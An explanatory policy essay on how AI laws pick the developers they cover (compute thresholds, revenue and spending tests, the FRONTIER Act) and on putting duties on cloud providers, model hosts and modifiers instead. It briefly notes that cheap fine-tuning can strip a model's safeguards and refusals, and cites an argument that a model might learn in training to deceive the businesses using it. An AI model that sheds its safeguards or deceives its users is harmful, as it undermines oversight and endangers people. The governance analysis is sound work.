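# Regulating AI hosts, cloud providers, deployers and distribution channels when developers are too many to list

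## Who stands between an AI model and its users, and why laws name developers

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. These laws work best when regulators can identify the developers, which is easy while a dozen companies train such models and harder once hundreds of firms and hobbyists can make or alter one.

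When developers are too many to list, lawmakers can instead put duties on the firms through which the activity passes, as older areas of law have done for decades. In AI, these intermediaries are the companies that rent out computing power, host model files, run models for customers, build models into products, or bring those products to the public.

### From training run to user

Suppose a company trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The model is now an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company, as its developer, chose the training data, knows what weaknesses it found in testing, and alone decided whether to release the model. Once the weights are public, the company cannot recall copies or see who is running them.

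The developer probably trained the model on rented chips. The compute provider, usually a cloud company, knows who pays the bill and how many chips they used for how long, and it can end the job by cutting off access. The finished files then go to a model host, a platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people upload and download models. The host has the files, the uploader's account details and the uploader's description of the model. It can take the model down, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

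A small firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further on the firm's own dataset. The dataset might consist of insurance contracts, or of examples that teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This firm is a downstream modifier, and its product is a derivative, a model made by altering, merging or compressing an existing one. The firm knows what it changed but may know very little about how the original model behaves outside the cases the firm has tried.

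Few businesses want to run a large model themselves, so an inference provider loads the derivative onto its own servers and answers requests for a fee. Questions and answers pass through its machines, and it can filter them or drop a customer. It often cannot tell what the answers are used for, since the customer may be another company's software relaying requests from thousands of people. An insurer that uses the service to draft claims letters is a deployer. It knows the purpose of the letters and whose claims are at stake, and it decides whether an employee reads each letter before it goes out. If the insurer offers the tool as an app, a distribution channel is also involved, such as an app store, a search engine, an advertising network or a payment firm. These companies see a product listing, a seller and a flow of money, and they can withdraw their service without handling the model.

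Real chains are often shorter. One company may train a model, run it and sell it to the public, so the developer also sees users' requests and can cut off their access. Or a person may download a model's weights and run them on a home computer, with no intermediary involved after the download.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Queen Mary University of London study that Microsoft, itself a large cloud company, helped to fund, that knowledge and control are split among several parties. They argue that developers know how a model can fail but not how it will be used. The firms that adapt models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less skilled. Users understand their own purposes but may not know about defects that somebody found further up the chain. Commercial secrecy keeps some of that knowledge from being shared, and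 some risks appear only when components from several firms interact. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law which puts the whole burden on one party holds it responsible for things it can neither know nor control. They would still leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, and add duties for others according to what each contributed and could have prevented. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add in *Regulating AI Agents* that the gaps in information widen with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

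### How the laws pick their developers

Legislators have mostly settled on one measurable quantity, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic.

| Law | Model test | Who carries the fullest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Developers of such models | In force |
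| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, and it only creates a presumption, whereas California's is part of the definition of a frontier model. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train therefore falls under the European presumption but outside California's definition. The AI Act imposes other duties along the chain, including some on deployers, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate models in use, finds that the Act's compute threshold takes no account of computation spent after training.

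AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the state's law, sets out two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those that also meet the revenue test, which counts affiliates' income and covers the preceding calendar year, are "large frontier developers". They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. A laboratory with ample investment but little revenue can therefore train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier.

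New York adopted the same tests only after amending its law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers who had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computation for all such models. It also counted some distilled models as frontier models. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs to reproduce its abilities, and the original bill text from the New York State Senate covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the statutes, describes how the March amendment removed both the spending tests and the distillation clause. Removing the clause lost less coverage than it might seem, because the $100 million condition already excluded small firms that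 distilled somebody else's model on a modest budget.

Both states count the computation that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first round of training and another 2 × 10^25 on refinement passes the 10^26 threshold. It is less clear how the laws treat a company that modifies someone else's model. A start-up might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^22. The total is well over the threshold, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used a ten-thousandth of the required amount. California's wording is the same. The natural reading is that the start-up has no obligations under either law. However, Cooley advises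 companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them, so practitioners do not seem to consider the question settled.

New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also requires the regulator to publish the names of those that have filed, which will create a public list of developers. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for a firm with half a billion dollars in revenue, although the state can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish or transmit the law's other required documents.

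Lawmakers had good reasons to start with developers. As Ansari recounts, a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations, and the results defined the frontier. Developers can estimate their training computation, so they know before they begin whether the law will apply. The revenue test spares small companies, an aim California's legislature stated in its findings. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin took the same approach in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill they proposed in July 2026. Its duties would vary with the developer's size, and Franklin described its target as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

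California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed to cover more than the current handful of developers. They also ordered the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. At present, outsiders rely largely on the developer's own account of how much computation it used.

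### How the number of developers grows

Open weights lengthen the list of developers the most, because any capable user can become one. Fine-tuning a model costs a small fraction of the original training and can change which requests the model will carry out. Ansari notes that it can remove safeguards built into the model, while controls on the platform that runs the model may stay in place. Merging and compressing models produces further versions, some small enough to run on a laptop.

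Distillation works even when the original model's weights are secret. The distiller sends a strong model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The current California and New York tests count only the computation the distiller uses, so the smaller model can gain much of the original's ability without acquiring its legal status.

As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and the list of covered developers grows. As training methods improve, the same ability takes fewer operations, so capable models fall below the threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. A fixed threshold would then cover more developers while missing more of the models that legislators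 were worried about when they set it.

The last route is computation at the moment of use. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that does more computation when it runs. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they would put the second model below every threshold in the table. Software that gives a middling model memory, tools and the ability to keep working on a task also makes it more capable without further training. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but are not sufficient on their own.

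These routes depend on intermediaries to different degrees. A model that relies on heavy computation in use needs many chips, which most people must rent, while a compressed model can run on a home computer without an intermediary. The existence of these routes doesn't prove that developer lists have already failed, since that depends on how many firms now train models near the frontier and how far open-weight models trail behind them.

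### When the law should bind a third party

The standard account of when to regulate an intermediary, Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), predates the web. Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. His examples included lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. He called this gatekeeper liability when a private party can disrupt the misconduct by withholding cooperation. For example, an auditor can disrupt a fraud that depends on signed accounts by refusing to sign them.

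*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability to the internet. The first is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. The argument for enlisting a cloud company is therefore stronger when its customer is an anonymous modifier in another country, whom fines can hardly reach, than when it is a large developer with offices and revenue. The second condition is that gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent the misconduct are missing or inadequate. A payment firm that loses money to fraud will screen merchants for fraud even if no law requires it, but it has less reason to care what an AI model does to strangers.

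The third is the hardest to meet. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers prefer and what alternatives the market offers them. Zittrain's example is Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The ruling had no practical effect on the spread of that kind of software, in part because newer file-sharing programs had no central service to shut down. Open-weight models running on personal machines are much like those programs in this respect.

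The fourth condition is that legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Two defamation cases from the 1990s show how a badly drawn duty can backfire. One court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and held it not liable for a newsletter on its system. Another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier responsibility, because Prodigy had tried to screen out objectionable posts. Together, the rulings gave cautious companies a reason not to screen posts. Defamation was also hard to police this way, since a bulletin-board operator would have had to judge whether each statement was true.

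Kraakman also weighed the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties, and he distinguished the roles a third party can play. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a model host does when it blocks a banned account. A chaperone follows a client closely over time and influences its conduct. A cloud company might be able to do this for its ten largest customers, but not for a million small ones.

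Later writers have been less confident in gatekeeper liability. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls such regimes "difficult if not impossible to justify" to wary policy makers, because a supporter has to show that adding the gatekeeper deters wrongdoing more cheaply than direct liability for the individuals and firms at fault. That burden seems fair, and it falls on every proposal to move AI duties away from developers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people subject to gatekeeping only as sources of misconduct, when they also have rights to expression and privacy. The law review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* finds that US securities law leaves gaps when several firms each perform part of the gatekeeping, and proposes making those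 firms cooperate. An AI chain with six or seven intermediaries could easily have similar gaps.

Kraakman's first two conditions decide whether anyone needs a gatekeeper at all. For choosing among AI intermediaries, the rest of the theory comes down to four questions:

1. **Does the activity pass through this party?** A duty on cloud companies does nothing about a model on a home computer, and a wrongdoer who can easily switch to another supplier only passes through by choice.
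2. **Can the party recognise the activity?** It may hold the relevant files or messages and still be unable to tell a harmful use from a lawful one.
3. **Can the party stop it?** Deleting a model page is within a host's power. Deleting the copies that people have already downloaded is not.
4. **What does this cost lawful users?** The price includes wrongful refusals, identity checks, higher fees and lost privacy, and it tends to rise as a regulator demands better answers to the second question.

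## The case for keeping duties on developers

Before a release, a model's developer does better on all four of those questions than any intermediary can. The developer controls every copy of the weights. Its staff can test the model with the safeguards off, compare it with earlier versions and check the training data to investigate odd behavior. They can add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. The cost falls on a company that has already spent heavily on training, and users don't have to prove who they are. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control, and no intermediary can restore it.

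Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the most worrying risks take shape during training. For instance, a model might learn to deceive people, and the businesses that later use it would have little chance of noticing and might be deceived themselves. Other risks come from the developer's conduct rather than the model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on its own managers. A host, a cloud company or a business using the model, such as an insurer drafting claims letters, would see none of this.

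They also argue that regulating users is costly. Until March 2025 Texas legislators were seriously considering HB 1709, a bill that would have required developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans or healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of the bill, read it to mean that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They acknowledge that a court might have refused to read it so broadly. Still, users far outnumber developers, so even a light duty on users adds up to a lot of paperwork.

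For regulators the attraction is practical. As Caputo (2025) describes it, large training runs use resources that governments can track, and the inputs roughly predict the capabilities that result. (Caputo doubted that this would last, because the methods behind new models were already changing.)

Developers may have some influence over how fast their number grows. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distil leading American models. The firm serving the model, usually the developer or its cloud partner, is best placed to notice such accounts.

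The case for keeping duties on developers holds only if the list of developers includes nearly everyone who can build a dangerous model, the list is short enough to supervise, and the regulator can reach the companies on it.

### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various training-compute thresholds. They projected that the total computation available for AI would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it goes into training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

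| Training computation | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Their intervals contained the true counts for every year from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak confirmation because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Later counts are a better check. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI knew of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 54 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 45 but inside the interval of 32 to 64. By 2025 many more models were above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which European rules for general-purpose models normally begin. The Stack's *Not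 sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch count of at least 201, with another 126 possible.

The forecast could understate or overstate a regulator's workload. Epoch's database includes only notable models, which lowers the medians, and the method ignores modified versions of existing models. But some of the models it counts will be available only in China, where American and European rules don't apply.

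There can also be fewer developers than models, because one firm may release several. If each firm above 10^26 FLOP has released three such models, 24 models come from eight firms. Kumar and Manning's method gives a rough upper limit on how many companies can train the largest models. They assume that the largest training run of a year uses between 5 and 50 percent of all the computation used that year for released models. At most two companies can do a run that size if it uses 50 percent, and at most twenty if it uses 5 percent. They expect the number to rise, but a regulator can supervise twenty companies.

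In the table, the median count is 23 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, 24 above 10^26 in 2026 and 27 above 10^27 in 2028. A regulator who wants to keep the cumulative list at about 25 models would therefore have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years.

### Keeping the list short

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, or to tie it to the frontier so that it adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning tried a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the intervals run from 6 to 35.

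According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, which goes further than California's yearly review. The Center would prefer Congress to direct the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see problems with both compute thresholds and capability tests. Computation is getting harder to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or used in a failed run that it restarted from a saved copy. It is also unclear whether running a model that keeps learning after release counts as training it. Some capable models also fall below the threshold. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models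 at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold would not bring such models under the law. A capability test gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

They propose regulating companies instead of models, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company is covered, the rules apply to everything it does that affects the risk, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models, and its small models as well as its big ones. They count five to ten firms that build frontier systems in the United States. They compare their approach to banking regulation. Regulators can approve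 drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a sound financial product can suddenly become unsound through something the bank does elsewhere.

This also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model, which is a nuisance when developers update their systems constantly. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, which could apply to companies that might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, and that evasion by so few well-known firms would be easy to spot.

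A spending test would have covered o1-mini, because it would have covered OpenAI. Its weakness is that it exempts, by design, a company that reproduces last year's best abilities for $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if highly dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer", though they think supervision of the leading firms would still be necessary. They mention large public spending to make infrastructure more resilient, and restrictions on possessing powerful models, which they expect would threaten personal liberty and fail without close international cooperation.

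### Adding the major modifiers

The other way to keep the list of developers manageable is to add only a few downstream modifiers to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

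If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for further training becomes a provider, but its duties cover only its own changes. It documents the modification and the new training data and leaves the rest to the original developer. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP has no provider duties, even though that is ninety times the amount at which a model built from scratch would normally count as general-purpose. Someone who uses 10^22 FLOP to train away the model's refusals would have to use a thousand times more to reach the threshold.

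Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the model above, this lowers the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24, so customers are worse off when a developer keeps its training computation secret. The one-third test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, says the original developer's own later work always counts as part of the same model, however much computation it uses.

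The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that modifiers would become providers only in exceptional circumstances and most businesses could build on existing models without worrying about the rule. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has based its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

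The one-third rule is a reasonable measure of effort but a poor measure of danger. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which most improvements to finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Improvements that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

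Williams and colleagues advise against rushing to regulate the people and organisations that modify existing AI models. There are too many of these modifiers, and they range from hobbyists to multinationals. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it. As of March 2025, the researchers could find surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm.

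They recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance, and that any law on original developers hold those developers responsible for foreseeable modifications. A developer could test what a hostile modifier might do with the model, vet customers who want to fine-tune it, monitor fine-tuning on its own servers, and leave a safety margin for improvements by others. Regulators should meanwhile investigate whether modified models are causing real harms. Some modifiers should have duties of their own only if those harms continue.

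Even then, the law would apply only to modifiers who altered a model it already covers. They must also have knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly, or have another reason to think that the change could create an unacceptable risk. One such reason might be that the modification used a large amount of computation. Williams and colleagues would initially set this threshold very high, for example at 10 percent of the one that brings original developers under the law, which would be 10^24 FLOP using the European threshold. Modifiers who met the test would register with the authorities and show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken measures to contain it.

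This is better targeted than the one-third rule because it covers a person who trains away refusals with 10^22 FLOP, but it is much harder to enforce. Someone who strips a model's safeguards in order to misuse it will not register, and the regulator would have to find them among thousands who make harmless modifications. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they suggest for original developers are impractical once the weights are public, and they leave to later research whether model hosts should have duties too.

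### What Congress is considering

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal of 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers, each of which must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
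| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published risk framework, a yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The bill combines the model test and the entity test. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an earlier discussion draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue. By counting spending, the new version covers more of the laboratories that have rich investors and few customers. It doesn't cover all of them, since a company that has spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would still be in the lowest tier. The spending threshold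 for large developers averages about $330 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. An order against an open-weight model would have to come before the weights are published. The bill partly addresses this timing, because releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification and so require a new public report.

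Two provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would matter if developers multiply. The first would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years, but only allow increases. This would permit the tenfold rise every two years needed to hold the list steady, but the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds if dangerous abilities became achievable below 10^26 operations. The second would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside verification and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users. So if the federal list failed, a state legislature would have more freedom to regulate businesses that use AI than to regulate the developers the list no longer covered.

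The only outsiders with substantial duties under the bill are the licensed verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Cloud companies and model hosts have no such duties in their own right. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A month later, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, its co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was seeking a committee vote in September and new provisions on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). These provisions would presumably add to developers' duties.

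*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would apply to the most advanced models, which in the United States belong to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the reported terms included no duties for intermediaries.

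Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier laboratories in November. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Only the laboratory can comply with this rule, since nobody else knows when it starts using a new model to help build the next one.

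Some control of this kind may already exist without a statute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for federal legislation, asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, the government can fairly easily restrain a handful of American companies this way, but no one else.

### Last year's frontier

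Many companies could train models at the frontier, or many could reach the level that the leaders reached a year or two earlier. Kumar and Manning's forecast gives little reason to expect the first soon, because each step up costs so much. The second is close to certain on the same forecast, in which the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows from 24 at the end of 2026 to 81 at the end of 2028. Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but not the second.

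Kumar and Manning note that whether the second problem matters depends on the kind of risk. Some risks are relative, meaning that they come from a model being better than everything the defenders have and fade as the defenders catch up. Other risks are absolute. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is as dangerous in its third year as in its first, unless defences have improved. For absolute risks, a list that follows the frontier drops companies whose models are still dangerous.

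The time an open-weight model takes to match a leading one therefore matters as much as the number of developers. Officials had assumed that Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, trail the American frontier by about six months. The two House committees wrote in November 2026 that this "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. In September an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

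The comparison needs some care because it comes from an American developer with a commercial interest in the subject and covers only one skill. The US standards agency NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date, but that doesn't settle whether it equals Mythos Preview. Five months is also not much less than six, so the pace of catching up may have changed very little. The more serious concern is that the leading developers' models now have abilities that the developers hesitate to release at all, and after a lag of the usual length those abilities become available to everyone.

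Developer duties still helped in this case. For five months the restricted model's abilities were not freely available, and defenders could use the time to find and repair weaknesses. But no American duty on developers could have stopped Zhipu from publishing. A regulator could easily list the company but would have few means of making it comply, even though, as the committees document, American businesses increasingly build on Chinese models. The case for developer duties is strong for companies a government can reach. The number of companies at the frontier doesn't yet undermine it, and one capable publisher abroad weakens it more than many new start-ups at home would.

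### Signs that a list has stopped working

The first thing to measure is the lag between restricted models and open-weight ones. It should be measured separately for each dangerous ability, because an average over many skills can hide a gap that has closed in one. A government institute could run the same tests on each restricted model and every strong open-weight release, then publish how many months the open-weight models took to catch up. In cybersecurity, the five-month lag is already shorter than the yearly audit cycle in the FRONTIER Act. The lag is too short to be useful when defenders need more time than that to fix the vulnerabilities the restricted model can find.

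A second measurement is the share of serious incidents that involve models from developers outside the list. The House committees cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. This single episode does not establish a trend. The share will also be hard to establish because people rename and adapt models and investigators may never identify the original, so any published figure would probably be too low.

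Regulators could also give models just below the threshold the same dangerous-capability tests as models above it. If several uncovered models match a covered one, as o1-mini matched larger models in 2024, the threshold no longer tracks the risk. An outside group like Epoch can also count the companies that appear to have trained models above the threshold, and anyone can compare that count with a public register of developers, such as the one New York will keep. Names missing from the register would point to concealment, a dispute over how to count computation, or developers beyond the regulator's reach.

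The last sign is a backlog at the regulator, such as unread frameworks and late audits. It is the easiest sign to see and the least worrying, because raising the threshold fixes it. A higher threshold is the wrong response to the other signs, because it removes more developers from the list when the problems already come from developers who aren't on it.

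## The case for regulating cloud and compute providers

A developer missing from a regulator's list still needs chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running together for months in a data centre with an enormous power supply. Few firms own that much hardware, and many developers rent it from them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government use this dependence by requiring compute providers to verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and report the risky ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expands the idea into a scheme in which providers would also protect models, check developers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules.

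The argument depends on computing hardware being physical. Inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than they can track a training method, which can be carried on a memory stick. Providers also measure how much computing each customer uses in order to bill for it. Renting out chips leaves more control than exporting them. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend a cloud account at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

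Regulating providers appeals to a regulator with too many developers to list because the providers do the searching. The regulator doesn't have to know that a start-up exists, because the provider will notice when the start-up orders 20,000 chips. Each provider serves many AI companies, and the firms that could host a frontier training run are far fewer than the banks that verify customers under money-laundering law. Heim and colleagues propose these duties as a complement to rules on developers, not as a replacement.

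### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe a compute provider as a potential securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider guards the models on its machines. It already locks its buildings, runs firewalls and keeps customers' work separate. The rest of the scheme depends on this security, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without a training run that anyone could notice. Heim and colleagues judge that current security stops most opportunistic attackers if customers also protect their own systems, but almost certainly doesn't stop state-backed hackers. They suggest holding providers that can host frontier training to higher standards, like those for data centres that store medical or defence data.

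As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who rented which machines and for how long, most of which it already collects for billing. Governments could use anonymous totals to track how much computing goes into AI, and after an incident investigators could trace a model to the account that trained it. Most records would stay with the provider until an authority made a lawful demand, although a regulator might want automatic reports of very large training runs.

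As a verifier, a provider checks what its customers tell it. Suppose a customer says it is training ten small models, each below the reporting threshold. The provider can compare that claim with how the chips were used, and ask for an explanation if they all worked as a single cluster for two months. It could also refuse to start a very large job until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues compare a regulator's requests for such checks to selective tax audits.

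An enforcer denies access, slows a job down or closes an account. Providers already have this power over accounts, but they can't reliably block a particular model, because recognising it would require inspecting the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification. A provider might act on information from the police, and a regulator might fine a violator and leave the account open. The separation seems wise, since a cloud company that both investigated and punished AI developers would often be judging its own competitors.

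Providers also need supervision, a lesson Egan and Heim draw from American banking. Regulators there failed to enforce reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on providers, a register of advanced chips and possibly licences for the largest data centre operators.

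### What a provider can see without reading customers' files

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services that make doing so technically impossible, so the scheme has to rely on information from outside the job. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and studied privacy policies to learn what information providers collect. The table summarises what they found.

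| Data | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it, yes |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, but the job usually becomes less efficient |
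| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computation | Yes, but the job usually becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the model is learning | The provider can't normally inspect it |

A provider can use billing data alone to estimate roughly the most computation a customer could have used to train a model on its chips. It multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and the hours of use, then reduces the result because chips don't run at full speed all the time. The estimate is a maximum because the customer may have divided the total among several jobs. Counters on the chips and readings of power use give a more accurate figure.

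Telling one kind of job from another is harder. Training a frontier model keeps a great many chips busy at a fairly constant level, and those chips exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

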